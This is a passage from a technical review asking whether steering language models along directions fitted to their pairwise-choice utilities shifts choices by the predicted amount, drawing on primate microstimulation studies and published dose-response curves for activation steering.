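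| What the vector does | Pair starting at 16% | Pair starting at 50% | Pair starting at 84% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises A's value relative to B's | 31% | 69% | 93% |
| Promotes the first slot, with A listed first | 31% | 69% | 93% |
| Promotes the first slot, with A listed second | 7% | 31% | 69% |
| Cuts choice noise by a third | 7% | 50% | 93% |
| Halves every preference through damage | 31% | 50% | 69% |

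A fall in noise gives exactly the rate that the value explanation predicts for the pair that starts at 84%, and damage gives exactly the predicted rate for the pair that starts at 16%. Even a precise numerical match is therefore weak evidence if all the pairs start on the same side of 50%, or if the steered option always comes first.

An experiment can rule out these three rival explanations without using utility units. Gilg and colleagues balanced both the presentation order and which task was steered, so the effects of a push towards a fixed letter, a change in noise or general damage would each cancel out, leaving the pooled rate of choosing the steered task at about 50%. Instead, that rate ran from about 1% at the most negative dose to about 99% at the most positive.

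The design does not rule out a vector that merely marks an option as the one to pick. Such a marker's effect follows the option when the order changes and reverses when the push reverses, as the effect of a value push does. The size of the shift can distinguish the two.

### How much the size adds

We have no particular reason to expect a marker to shift choices by the amount the utility model predicts. If its gain could lie anywhere between 0.1 and 10, with every doubling equally likely, it would fall between 0.8 and 1.25 about 10% of the time. If a direction that carries utility always gave a gain in that range, observing such a gain would multiply the odds of the value explanation over the marker explanation by ten. Observing only that choices shifted in the expected direction would leave those odds unchanged, since both explanations predict it.

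The factor of ten depends on the assumed spread of gains and on the precision of the test. If an experiment can show only that the gain lies between 0.5 and 2, a marker would pass 30% of the time and the factor would fall to about three. Uncertainty about the probe's scale also weakens the evidence, because a true value direction may then miss the range.

Comparing pairs with different amounts of noise provides a further check. Under the utility model, a pair with twice the noise should shift half as far. A vector that acts after the language model has compared the options would instead shift both pairs by the same amount, so if its gain were 1 on the less noisy pair, it would be 2 on the noisier one. This check requires good estimates of the noise, s, for each pair, which are harder to get than estimates of average utility.

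### What a match would leave open

A gain of 1 can arise almost automatically if researchers train the probe too late in the computation. Near the model's output, the log-odds between the two answer letters are an almost linear function of the activation at the last token of the prompt, and a Bradley-Terry fit equates those log-odds with the utility difference. A probe trained there to predict utility differences would find the direction that sets the log-odds. Adding one unit along it would raise the log-odds by about one unit, but the direction would represent the finished decision rather than the values that led to it.

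Steering at the options' own tokens makes this explanation less plausible. A token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the first option's tokens cannot contain the result of a comparison with the second. The model may have begun comparing the options by the time it processes the second option's tokens, so an experimenter could steer only the first option and check whether the shift is d/s.

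Even if the numbers match, the direction might represent something the model later uses to compute a task's value, such as how easy the task looks, rather than the value itself. Steering would then change the value, perhaps by the predicted amount if the tasks differed mainly in how easy they looked. Testing the same gain on tasks that differ in other ways would help to rule this out. A match also doesn't show that the model relies on the direction when nobody is steering it. Testing that requires removing the direction and checking whether the model's choices change.

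### Equivalent stimuli in the visual cortex

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem when they asked whether neurons whose activity predicts an animal's choices also influence those choices. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes experiments in which rhesus monkeys watched a patch of dots, some moving together in one direction and the rest moving at random. The monkeys reported the shared direction by looking at one of two lights.

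The researchers placed an electrode in the middle temporal area (MT), a part of the visual cortex where more than 90% of neurons respond selectively to the direction of motion. Neighbouring neurons there prefer similar directions, so a small current can activate a group with the same preference. On a random half of trials, they passed a 10-microamp current through the electrode while the dots were visible.

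Stimulation made the monkeys report the neurons' preferred direction more often. It had a statistically significant effect at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys, and 29 of those effects were towards the preferred direction. Newsome and colleagues expressed the size of the effect as the extra percentage of dots that would have had to move together to change the choices by the same amount. This equivalent stimulus was 7.7% in one experiment and 20.1% in another.

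The experimenters also had to rule out the possibility that stimulation pushed the monkey towards a particular eye movement, as steering could push a language model towards a particular answer letter. The preferred direction, and therefore the light the monkey looked at to report it, varied widely between sites, so a fixed effect on eye movements could not explain the consistent bias. In one case, two sites only a quarter of a millimetre apart had opposite preferred directions, and stimulating them biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions. The effect weakened greatly or disappeared when the dots were outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons respond to.

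Newsome and colleagues expressed the effect of electrical stimulation as an equivalent change in the stimulus, much as a steering effect can be expressed in units of utility, but they did not predict the size of the effect in advance. They could not be sure which neurons the current activated, and the size of the effects surprised them. Steering a language model has an advantage because the experimenter knows exactly which vector was added.

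### A numerical prediction for the parietal cortex

In *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) stimulated 24 sites in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of two monkeys, which could answer as soon as they were ready. Neurons in LIP respond to the locations of possible eye movements, and their activity rises as evidence accumulates for looking at a given target.

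Stimulation biased choices towards the target represented by the stimulated neurons, as much as 2.1% extra motion would have in one monkey and 1.0% in the other. But in the first monkey, it sped up choices of that target as much as 4.3% extra motion would have, and slowed choices of the opposite target as much as 7.7% would have, so no single amount of added motion fitted all three effects.

To explain the discrepancy, Hanks and colleagues used a model in which the brain adds up noisy evidence until the running total, which they call the decision variable, reaches one of two bounds. A current that mimics extra motion adds to the evidence at every moment, so its effect builds up. A current that acts on the total itself adds one fixed offset, which in this model changes response times more than choices.

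In the first monkey, the best fit for LIP stimulation was an offset of 16.9% of the distance to the bound, with almost no added evidence. The best fit for MT stimulation in the same animal was added evidence equivalent to 9.3% extra motion, with almost no offset. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) found that MT stimulation also speeds decisions for the preferred direction and slows decisions for the opposite one. Stimulating either area therefore shifts both choices and response times in the expected direction, but the relative sizes of those effects indicated where each area acts in the decision.

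After the experiment, Hanks and colleagues also calculated how large the LIP effect should have been. From the MT results, they estimated that stimulation adds about 5 spikes per second to a neuron's firing rate. In earlier recordings from the first monkey, LIP activity rose by 27 spikes per second during a decision, from 42 near the start to 69 at the end. Five spikes per second is 18.5% of that rise, close to the fitted offset of 16.9%. In a steering test, the ratio of the fitted effect to the predicted one, here 0.91, would be the gain.

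For the second monkey, the same assumed push predicts an offset of 10.5%, but the fitted offset was 4.7% (95% confidence interval 0.6% to 8.8%), which gives a gain of 0.45. This prediction was less secure because nobody had recorded from the animal's LIP or stimulated its MT. Hanks and colleagues describe even the agreement they found as "not particularly telling" because it rests on so many approximations. A match in a language model would deserve the same caution if it depended on a guessed conversion between activations and utility.

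The experimenters could exclude some rival explanations with more confidence. Added noise would have made both choices faster and less accurate without favouring either. If stimulation had affected the eye movements themselves, it should also have changed response times in control trials with a single target, but the change in those trials averaged less than 2 milliseconds.

### Stimulating neurons that encode value

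The closest precedent for steering fitted utilities is an experiment on monkeys choosing between juices. In *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices* (2020), Ballesta, Shi and colleagues stimulated a region at the front of the brain where some neurons fire in proportion to the value of one of the juices. Neurons for different juices are mixed together, so an electrode cannot raise the value of one juice alone.

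The experimenters used the fact that these neurons adapt to the values on offer. A neuron covers roughly the same range of firing rates whether its juice varies a little or a lot in value. An extra spike therefore represents more value when the range is wide. If juice A's values span twice the range of juice B's, the same increase in firing should add twice as much to A's value as to B's. From this they derived the predicted change in the relative value of the juices:

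δρ = (δr/Δr)(ΔV(A) − ΔV(B)) / u(B).

Here ρ is the number of units of B worth one unit of A, and δr/Δr is the added firing as a fraction of the neurons' full range. ΔV is the range of values offered for each juice, and u(B) is the value of one unit of B. Stimulation should move choices towards the juice with the wider range, and the shift should grow with the difference between the ranges.

Across 97 sessions at 50 microamps, the correlation between the shift and the difference in ranges was about 0.34. In 33 cases the experimenters ran two sessions in a row with the same juices and the electrode in the same place, changing only the quantities on offer. The bias tended to change with the ranges, which is evidence against an effect of the electrode's position or of a particular juice. The slope of the probit model fitted to the choices did not change systematically, so the current had shifted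 the curves without adding noise.

The equation predicts a specific size for the shift only if the experimenter knows δr/Δr, which Ballesta and colleagues did not measure. They tested the sign of the shift and its relation to the ranges, but left the gain as a free parameter. Their result is still harder to explain as a simple bias, because a fixed preference for one juice would not change with that juice's range.

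Currents of 100 microamps or more instead biased the monkeys against whichever juice was on the screen during stimulation, and made choices more variable when applied during the second offer. The relation to the value ranges disappeared. A later paper from the same laboratory, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, found that weak stimulation can disrupt the comparison without altering the values of the offers. The noise and damage explanations therefore describe real effects, and a method that raises value at one dose can disrupt choice at another.

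### When silencing an area changes little

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) also studied LIP and MT, but silenced them with a drug instead of stimulating them. They first measured how well each area's activity predicted choices when the visual stimulus stayed the same, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. LIP neurons averaged 0.70 and MT neurons 0.54.

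Silencing had the opposite pattern of effects. The monkeys' sensitivity to motion fell by 68.5% in six MT sessions and by 3.7% in 21 LIP sessions. The LIP drop was not statistically significant, and the monkeys' choices in those sessions showed no bias. The drug had clearly worked in LIP, because it made the monkeys look less often towards the affected side in a separate task where they could freely choose either target.

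So LIP, the area where Hanks and colleagues had found a roughly predictable effect of stimulation, was dispensable or nearly dispensable for the same kind of judgement. Katz and colleagues suggest that its decision signals may reflect secondary processes, and that stimulation may have worked by activating connected areas. They accept that other areas could do the same job in parallel, but they found no sign of compensation within or between sessions. In six more experiments, both targets were on the affected side, which reduced the possible contribution of the opposite hemisphere, and there was still no clear deficit.

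Later studies put more emphasis on how the brain compensates for a silenced area. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* (2022) reports that silencing the parietal cortex does impair decisions, but that the brain compensates on two time scales. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* (Fetsch, Odean and colleagues, 2018) found that even suppressing MT biased judgements only temporarily. If the animal has had time to adjust, silencing an area can therefore have a small average effect even when the area normally contributes to the decision.

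Experiments on value in rodents conflict as well. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, silenced part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats and saw no change in their choices between goods. They had found the same in earlier work on a neighbouring part. The silencing was effective, because it changed the same rats' behaviour in another task. In mice, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that silencing a nearby area made choices between juices much more erratic.

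### The case against requiring a match

These experiments suggest one reason a direction could carry utility and still have a gain below 1. The model may store the same value in several places. Suppose it keeps one copy at the option's tokens and another at a later token, and averages them when it chooses. If the later token collected its copy before the steered layer, the added vector raises the first copy by d and leaves the second unchanged. The average then rises by d/2, so the gain is 0.5 even though the direction carries utility in exactly the right unit.

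Copies within the same activation are less of a problem. Ridge regression gives equal weight to identical copies, so steering along the probe's direction would move them together. Redundancy is more likely to lower the gain when the copies lie at different tokens or layers, where one intervention doesn't reach them all.

The model may also respond nonlinearly to value. Lowering a good option's value might sharply reduce its chance of being chosen, while raising it further might make little difference. Gilg and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they steered only one of two benign tasks. Steering the task down completely controlled the choice at high doses, but steering it up gave only a small boost. A single gain would describe such a response badly, whether or not the direction carries value.

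Later layers may also counteract the added vector. They rescale their inputs and combine them with information from other tokens, and either process could weaken an unusual activation, even though the model cannot relearn a task during a run as a monkey might. The vector would then be too small by the time the model compares the options, even if it was the right size when the experimenter added it.

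Finally, the utility model may be wrong. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examines open-weight models' choices in four domains, including which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people to sacrifice, and reports that several rankings predict the choices better than one. Suppose a model uses one ranking on half of trials, where A leads B by 2 probits, and another on the rest, where B leads A by 2. Its overall rate of choosing A is 50%. Steering that adds 1 probit to A under both rankings raises the rate to only 58%. An experimenter who fitted a single utility scale would report a gain of 0.2 probits and might wrongly blame the steering direction for the shortfall.

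### What a mismatch can still test

A gain other than 1 therefore counts against the specific claim that the model compares the probe's estimates on their fitted scale, but it doesn't refute a causal role for the direction. Someone who says the direction represents utility whatever the gain is claims only that it influences choices, which a direction marking "the one to pick" would also do.

These objections are useful when they lead to predictions of their own. If the gain is 0.5 because the model has two equal copies of the value and only one was steered, steering both should raise it to 1. If the response to value is nonlinear, plotting the fitted utilities of unsteered options against the probe's estimates should show a curve, which the experimenter can use to predict the shifts before steering. If later layers counteract the steering vector, a probe at those layers should show a smaller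 change in value, and that smaller change should predict the choices. If the model mixes more than one ranking, the gain should be closer to 1 in prompts that lead it to use only one.

How much a mismatch matters also depends on what the direction is used for. Someone who only wants to change a model's choices can measure the effect and adjust the dose, as simulation researchers already do. But someone who reads a difference of 2 on the probe as twice the preference of a difference of 1 needs the scale to be right, and a strong steering effect with an unexplained gain isn't enough to show that.

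## Do choice log-odds rise in proportion to steering strength?

A single gain can describe a steering effect only if doubling the dose doubles the shift in log-odds or probits. In most published experiments, the shift is roughly proportional to the dose when doses are small, but levels off or shrinks at larger doses. Nearly all of these experiments steer personality traits or other concepts rather than fitted utilities, so they are better evidence about the shape of the response than about its size.

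### Why a straight line is the natural guess

A language model computes a score for every possible next token, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the numbers in its final activation. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. The total cancels in the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, so the log-odds between the answers "A" and "B" equal the difference between their logits. Doubling the steering vector added to the final activation doubles the change in every logit, and therefore doubles the change in the log-odds.

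Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, work this out for a simplified model with no layers between the steered activation and the logits. Their steering vector is the average activation on prompts that express a concept, minus the average on prompts that don't. Steering with strength α multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM) and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. M is the token's average log-probability after the first set of prompts minus its average after the second set. For two answers, this gives

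log[P(A)/P(B)] = unsteered log-odds + α(M(A) − M(B)).

The probability of a single answer can fall as steering strength increases, even while its log-odds against another answer rise. Suppose a model gives 45% to "A", 45% to "B" and 10% to some other word, and that M is 1, 0 and 2 respectively. At a strength of 1, the probability of "A" rises to 51%. At a strength of 3, it drops to 18% because the probability of the other word has risen to 81%. The log-odds of A over B still rise in proportion to strength, from 0 to 1 to 3. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of most tokens rise and then fall like this in their model, and they observed the same pattern in real ones. An experimenter who tracked only the probability of "A" would wrongly conclude that the larger dose had weakened the preference for A over B.

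The slope in this simplified model depends only on unsteered behaviour, so a researcher could calculate it in advance, as a test of fitted utilities requires. In real models this seems to work only near the output. At very large doses, the tokens with the most extreme M generally came to dominate at the final layer, but not at intermediate layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) applies a similar approximation throughout the network and finds that steering works better for concepts that the model's output readout can already detect at the steered layer. A value direction added at the options' own tokens acts less directly, because it can affect the answer only through later layers that carry information from those tokens to the end of the prompt.

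Those layers also limit the range of steering strengths over which the log-odds can rise linearly. A transformer repeatedly rescales its activations to a standard size, so a very long steering vector dominates them. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that adding the same vector at every token makes the logits approach fixed values that don't depend on the prompt as the strength grows, so the log-odds must eventually flatten.

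A proportional rise in choice log-odds at small steering strengths is weak evidence about value, because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range. To support the fitted utilities, the rise must also stay linear over a range wide enough to cover the natural differences between options, and its slope must match the prediction.

For one-letter answers, the softmax is a reason to measure shifts in log-odds rather than probits. If the log-odds rise exactly in proportion to the dose, a pair that starts at 50% moves by 0.62 probits when its log-odds rise by 1, but by 2.10 probits when they rise by 4, which is 15% less than four times the first shift. An analyst working in probits could mistake this shortfall for saturation.

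### A straight line fitted to persona questions

Bigelow and colleagues give the most extensive evidence for a linear response. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether various statements were something it would say, using 1,000 questions for each of five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilist, and convinced that life has no meaning. "Yes" matched the persona on half the questions and "No" on the other half, so a general push towards "Yes" would cancel out. They also placed up to 128 example answers in the prompt, all consistent with the persona. Their model of the log-odds of a matching answer is

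log-odds = b + a·m + γ·Nᵏ,

where m is the multiplier on the steering vector, N is the number of examples and b is the baseline. The exponent k is below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before.

For each persona, the four constants a, b, γ and k were fitted to average answers at 29 doses and 25 prompt lengths. The correlation of 0.98 for held-out doses is an average over the five personas and covers the whole grid of doses and prompt lengths. Adding examples can take the model from rarely matching the persona to almost always matching it, and this alone produces much of the variation the formula has to explain. The correlation could therefore stay high even if the effect of dose were only roughly linear.

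The slope a is still estimated from steering data, but a test of fitted utilities would have to predict it. In theory, a is proportional to the squared length of the concept's true direction, but the steering vectors only approximate that direction. Bigelow and colleagues held out three neighbouring doses at a time, usually keeping steered data on both sides, so predicting the held-out results was mostly interpolation.

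Their additivity result is more directly relevant to choices between options. If steering adds a fixed amount to the log-odds however many examples the prompt contains, the formula can predict how many examples it takes to make a matching answer more likely than not, and how much steering lowers that number. Predicted and observed numbers correlated at 0.97. Additivity resembles the prediction that steering at a given strength shifts the log-odds equally for every pair of options, except that the baselines here differ because of the examples in the prompt, not the options.

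The fits used averages over 100 prompts at each setting, so individual prompts may have responded unevenly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) defines steerability as the slope of the average logit difference over seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, and separately counts the prompts on which steering moves the logit difference the wrong way. Averaging logit differences avoids the flattening caused by averaging choice rates, but the average slope can still be positive when many prompts have negative slopes.

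The formula of Bigelow and colleagues held for multipliers between −3 and 3 for the first three personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilist personas. Beyond those limits the answers drifted towards 50%, even when the prompt contained many examples. A multiplier of 1 adds the full average difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of answer, so the formula held somewhat beyond the differences that occur naturally. It also worked well in Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B, but steering had no clear effect in phi-4-mini.

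### Where the line bends

Xu and colleagues extend the formula to larger doses. They use "utility" to mean a model's ability to give a coherent answer that suits the task, which is unrelated to fitted utilities, so "competence" is a clearer name for it here.

In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the log-odds of an answer expressing the steered concept typically changed in a nearly straight line at small multipliers, bent in a transitional region and then flattened. Competence was highest near zero and fell as the multiplier grew in either direction. Xu and colleagues account for both curves with the decay factor D, which multiplies both the original preference and the steering term αm. For positive multipliers, its full form is

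D(m) = [1 + (m − m₊)²/L]^(−p).

Here m₊ is the multiplier at which the steered activation is closest to normal, L sets how far steering can go before the damage becomes serious, and p controls how steeply D then falls. Negative multipliers have their own three constants.

If m₊ is zero, p determines how the steering term behaves at large doses. With p = ½, the term levels off. With p = 1, it peaks at m = √L, where it is half as large as it would be if it had kept rising in a straight line, and then shrinks. It falls below that line well before the peak, by 10% at a third of the peak dose and 20% at half the peak dose.

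For steering vectors, the formula explained between 93% and 99% of the variation in the log-odds. But it has up to nine adjustable constants, enough to fit many different smooth curves. In a harder check, Xu and colleagues fitted the curves to training questions and applied them unchanged to test questions. With difference-of-means vectors in Gemma, the share of variation explained (R²) was 0.99 for power-seeking and −0.14 for psychopathy. A negative value means that the curve predicted worse than a flat line at the average. In Qwen, the values ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. Refitting the formula to Gemma's psychopathy test questions raised R² to 0.89, so the formula still fit the new questions well, but with different constants. Since gain depends on one of those constants, a gain measured on one set of pairs may not hold on another.

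Simple properties of a vector do not seem to predict the response either. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between how well a vector's two sets of training activations separate and how strongly steering brings out the behaviour. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports three kinds of response among five agent traits. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with the dose until the model's behaviour abruptly collapsed. Eagerness to use tools got worse at intermediate doses and then settled into a new pattern. For persistence and risk calibration, steering only suppressed the model's usual behaviour. Probe accuracy did not predict which traits could be steered. The probe for risk calibration explained more variation than the one for deference (R² of 0.80 against 0.74), but of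 the two, only deference could be steered.

These two papers score what a model writes or does, which can change abruptly while the underlying log-odds change smoothly. The same caution applies to Pinto's dose-response fits, which reject a proportional response but are based on rates of behaviour. He prefers to compare the doses that produce equal effects, which does not require a linear response and still works near a ceiling, where differences in effect size disappear.

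### A sign that reversed at one layer

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B as it picked 1, 2 or 3 to earn that many points. Some prompts added that picking 3 would cause pain, and others that picking 2 would bring pleasure. The steering direction was the average activation on pleasure prompts minus the average on pain prompts. Bianco and Shiller added it at the last token of the prompt and measured the logit of "2" minus the logit of "3", which was 1.25 without steering.

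| Layer steered | Change at the largest positive dose | Change at the largest negative dose |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.13 | −1.50 |
| 11 | +0.81 | −1.31 |
| 12 | +0.63 | −0.88 |
| 13 | −0.69 | +0.56 |
| 14 | +1.19 | −1.03 |
| 15 | +0.94 | −1.56 |

If choice log-odds rose in proportion to steering strength, positive and negative pushes of equal size would change them by equal and opposite amounts. Layer 14 came close to this, but at layer 10 the negative push had twelve times the effect of the positive one. At layer 13 both effects reversed sign, so a test of that layer alone would have suggested that pleasure pushes the model towards 3.

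The reversal is weaker evidence against a value account than it seems, because the account doesn't clearly predict the sign of the effect in this design. Pain attached to 3 and pleasure attached to 2 both favour 2 over 3, so switching from one kind of prompt to the other could raise or lower the margin. Contrastive steering of two options avoids this ambiguity.

Bianco and Shiller also report an essentially flat response at small doses, which would contradict proportionality, but rounding could have hidden a small change. The margins they report are all multiples of 1/32, or about 0.03, while a proportional response at layer 15 would change the margin by only about 0.01 at a dose of 2 (the largest dose was 200). The local slopes they list for the six layers don't show whether the response was flat at small doses, because each equals the change at a dose of 200 divided by 200.

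As a check on their method, they steered along the direction that separates the output weights for "2" and "3". This vector is guaranteed to raise the margin between the two answers if it is added just before the logits. They added it at layer 15 of 42, so the check also showed that its effect survived the remaining layers. Near zero, the margin rose by 0.41 per unit of dose. At that rate, a dose of 200 in either direction would change the margin by 83. The observed changes were +49.8 and −59.2, or 60% and 72% of the predicted size. The response was therefore well below linear at the largest doses, even for a direction chosen for its direct effect on the answer.

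Their results also illustrate why a test should compare the two answers with each other. When they steered layer 15 along the pain-pleasure direction, the dose correlated at only 0.20 with the probability of "2" among all tokens, but at 0.94 with its probability when they counted only "2" and "3".

### Steering that weakens preferences

*Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* reports another departure from a uniform shift. Steering Qwen3-4B along a probe's direction raised the probability of word orders the model disfavoured and lowered the probability of those it favoured. The experiment used 75 pairs of words in eight languages and compared the probabilities of the two possible orders. The probe was trained to predict the strength of the usual preference, measured as how far an order's frequency in real text was from 50%, regardless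 of which order was more common.

On the log-odds scale, this looks more like damage, which shrinks existing preferences, than a change in value, which should shift the log-odds equally.

The probe learned the strength of preferences, not their direction. If steering with it controlled that strength, positive doses should sharpen preferences and negative doses should weaken them, or the reverse. The clearest flattening came from large positive doses, but negative doses also weakened the model's preference about "men and women" in several languages. General damage to the model would explain weakening from both positive and negative doses at least as well as a change in preference strength alone.

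### Dose curves for choices over time

Mráz and Shenk's experiments on Qwen3-32B come closer to ordinary preferences. They built a direction from the difference between long-term and short-term answers to 400 questions and added it at the last prompt token and every generated token. The added vector had a maximum length of 128, which was 36% to 63% of the typical activation length, depending on the layer. Doses of 16 or less stayed below 8%.

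When Mráz and Shenk sampled answers to 100 new questions, the unsteered model chose the long-term answer 74.3% of the time. Steering at layer 44 with the largest dose lowered this to 40.6% in one direction and raised it to 91.4% in the other. The fall is about twice the rise in percentage points, but the changes in log-odds are nearly equal in size (−1.44 and +1.30), as a linear response predicts. However, the percentages pool questions with different baselines and exclude answers that an automatic parser could not classify, which made up 12% at the largest long-term dose.

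In the money choices, the apparent shape of the response depends on the measure. At layer 40, the model chose the later payment 36.3% of the time under the largest short-term push, 54.7% without steering and 80.4% under the largest long-term push. The long-term push had the larger effect in log-odds (1.22 against 0.75), but the short-term push had the larger effect on the ratio of payments at which the model was indifferent, raising it by a factor of 3.1 while the long-term push lowered it by a factor of 2.4. Both measures summarise the same answers, but the choice rate counts all eight tested ratios equally, half of which lie between 1 and 1.5, while the indifference measure spaces the ratios by their logarithms. Only curves for individual pairs could show whether the response itself was symmetric.

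Mráz and Shenk also steered the model on 180 trip-planning requests. Moderate long-term steering improved its score on commonsense checks, such as whether the itinerary was plausible, but the largest long-term dose lowered it. They suspect the text was starting to lose coherence. The same dose at the same layer still moved the money choices in the expected direction, so a choice curve that keeps rising doesn't prove that the model is otherwise working normally.

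### Which doses a test can use

The steering strength at which log-odds stop rising linearly is not a fixed share of the activation length. Gilg and colleagues, steering preferences in Gemma-3-27B, reported nothing above 6% of that length because the text became less coherent, while Mráz and Shenk still obtained orderly choices at several times that share. The two experiments used different models, directions and tokens. The persona results suggest it is better to start with doses up to about the size of the natural contrast that defines the direction. For a value direction, the equivalent limit would be about the size of the differences in fitted utility among real options.

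The experimenter would then have to check on held-out pairs that the response over that range is proportional, symmetric and equal across pairs. The total probability of the two permitted answers should also stay close to its unsteered level. This total corresponds to competence in Xu and colleagues' analysis, and it can reveal damage that does not show up in the log-odds between the two answers.

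Using doses beyond the range where log-odds rise linearly can produce a false match as well as a false mismatch. Suppose the true gain is 1.3 and the response decays as in the formula of Xu and colleagues, with p = 1. At slightly more than half the peak dose, the decay removes 23% of the shift, so an indifferent pair shows an apparent gain of exactly 1. Keeping doses below a third of the peak limits this error to 10%, which is still a large part of the tolerance if only gains between 0.8 and 1.25 count as a match.

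Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that, for small doses, the loss in a model's general ability to predict text grows with the square of the steering strength. Halving a small dose therefore halves the shift in log-odds but cuts this loss to a quarter. However, a smaller shift takes more trials to detect from sampled choices, and even log-odds read directly from the model need enough numerical precision to register it. If log-odds stop rising in proportion to dose before the steered difference is as large as a typical difference between real options, the experimenter can still measure the slope at small doses, but cannot test whether the model treats a steered difference of ordinary size like a natural one.

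## What happened when directions fitted to pairwise choices were steered?

Gilg and colleagues came closest to running the full dose-response test. They fitted utilities to Gemma-3-27B's choices between tasks, found a direction that predicts those utilities, and steered new choices along it. At the largest doses, steering decided nearly every choice. But they did not calculate how large the effect should have been. When they steered only one of the two tasks, the results did not match the additive shift that the utility model predicts. Two other groups steered directions found in a similar way but measured the effect in other ways.

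### Does the direction follow the model's preferences?

The probe that Gilg and colleagues trained on Gemma's activations predicted the utilities of unseen tasks with a correlation of about 0.87. They measured those utilities in a separate run of comparisons, so the probe could not score well by reproducing chance errors in its training data.

Both papers also tested how well a task's wording alone predicts the utilities. They trained the same kind of probe on a text encoder, a model that turns text into numbers but makes no choices. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the probe on a small encoder reached a correlation of 0.35 on topics left out of training, compared with 0.82 for the probe on Gemma's activations. The later paper used a much larger encoder, and Gemma's activations still predicted the utilities better.

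A harder check is to change the model's preferences while the task stays the same. In his earlier post, Gilg did this with prompts such as "You hate cheese", writing a positive and a negative version for each of eight topics. He measured how much each prompt changed Gemma's rate of choosing each task and the probe's score for that task. The two changes correlated at 0.95 among tasks about the prompt's topic and at 0.65 across all tasks. In another experiment, he changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character was either fascinated by a subject or disliked it. When he compared the two versions, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases.

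In these experiments, a prompt moves the probe's score and choices move with it, which amounts to a natural dose-response curve. Its slope, in probits, would show how far choices usually move when the score rises by one unit. Comparing steering's effect with that slope would avoid some of the difficulties of calibrating the probe. But a correlation does not give the slope, and the post reports behavioural changes as differences in choice rates, which are smaller near 0% and 100% for the same shift in probits.

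### The first steering result

The earlier post reports a much weaker steering effect than the paper. When Gilg applied contrastive steering to the 300 close pairs, a dose of 3% of the activation norm shifted the choice rate by about 17 percentage points.

He does not say whether the 17-point shift is measured from the unsteered rate or between opposite pushes. For a pair that starts at 50%, each push shifts the choice by 0.44 probits under the first reading and 0.21 under the second. He doesn't name the steered layer either, but he used the probe from layer 31 of 62, which predicted utilities best, and presumably added the vector at that layer too.

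The effect of steering peaked at a dose of 3%, although the text stayed coherent up to about 5%. If the vector simply added to an option's value, the effect would have kept growing over that range. Either the response was already nonlinear, or steering had begun to do damage that a coherence judge could not yet detect.

Some of the 300 pairs were probably less close than they looked. Gilg averaged the unsteered rates over both presentation orders, and he notes that the set therefore includes pairs in which the model always picks the first task. Modest steering would hardly change those choices, so the 17 points may understate the effect on pairs that were close in utility.

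### Why layer 23 worked better

Gilg and colleagues steered 150 pairs of tasks at layer 23. The model chose the steered task about 1% of the time at a dose of −6% and about 99% of the time at +6%. If the shift in probits is proportional to the dose, a dose of +3% would raise the rate from 50% to about 88%.

The later experiment used a different task pool, a set of pairs with a balanced mix of harmful and benign tasks, and a probe that read a different token at the boundary between the user's turn and the model's. The change of token is unlikely to matter much, since probes at the neighbouring tokens predicted utilities almost equally well.

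The choice of layer is the likelier cause. Gilg and colleagues repeated the steering at 20 layers with a dose of 5%, each with a probe trained at that layer. The effect rose sharply from layer 17, peaked at layer 23 and collapsed above layer 35. They place the effective range at layers 17 to 26, which excludes layer 31. The probe generalised best at layer 32, so choosing the steering layer by probe accuracy would also have missed the range.

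Another experiment in the paper suggests why later layers respond less. The researchers ran a pair of tasks in one order, saved the activations at the token that closes the user's turn, and pasted them into a run with the tasks in the opposite order. If the activations at that token already encoded the choice, pasting them should make the model switch. Pasting at any single layer up to 24 had almost no effect. Pasting at layers 28 to 34 reversed the choice more than half the time, but pasting at layer 35 again had almost no effect.

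So the closing token seems to hold the choice by layer 28, and later layers read it from there. A vector added to the tasks' own tokens at layer 23 can still influence what reaches the closing token, but by layer 31 much of the information has already moved. This also fits an odd result in the earlier post, where Gilg also asked Gemma to rate single tasks. Steering at the task's tokens made no noticeable difference to the ratings, while steering at the start of the model's turn clearly shifted them in two of three answer formats.

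The activations at the closing token partly encode a position in the list. When Gilg and colleagues pasted them into a prompt with two unrelated tasks, the choice still switched 31% of the time, compared with 84% when the tasks were the same. Steering at that token could therefore push the model towards a slot regardless of which task is in it, which is a good reason to steer at the tasks' own tokens instead.

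### What a swing from 1% to 99% implies

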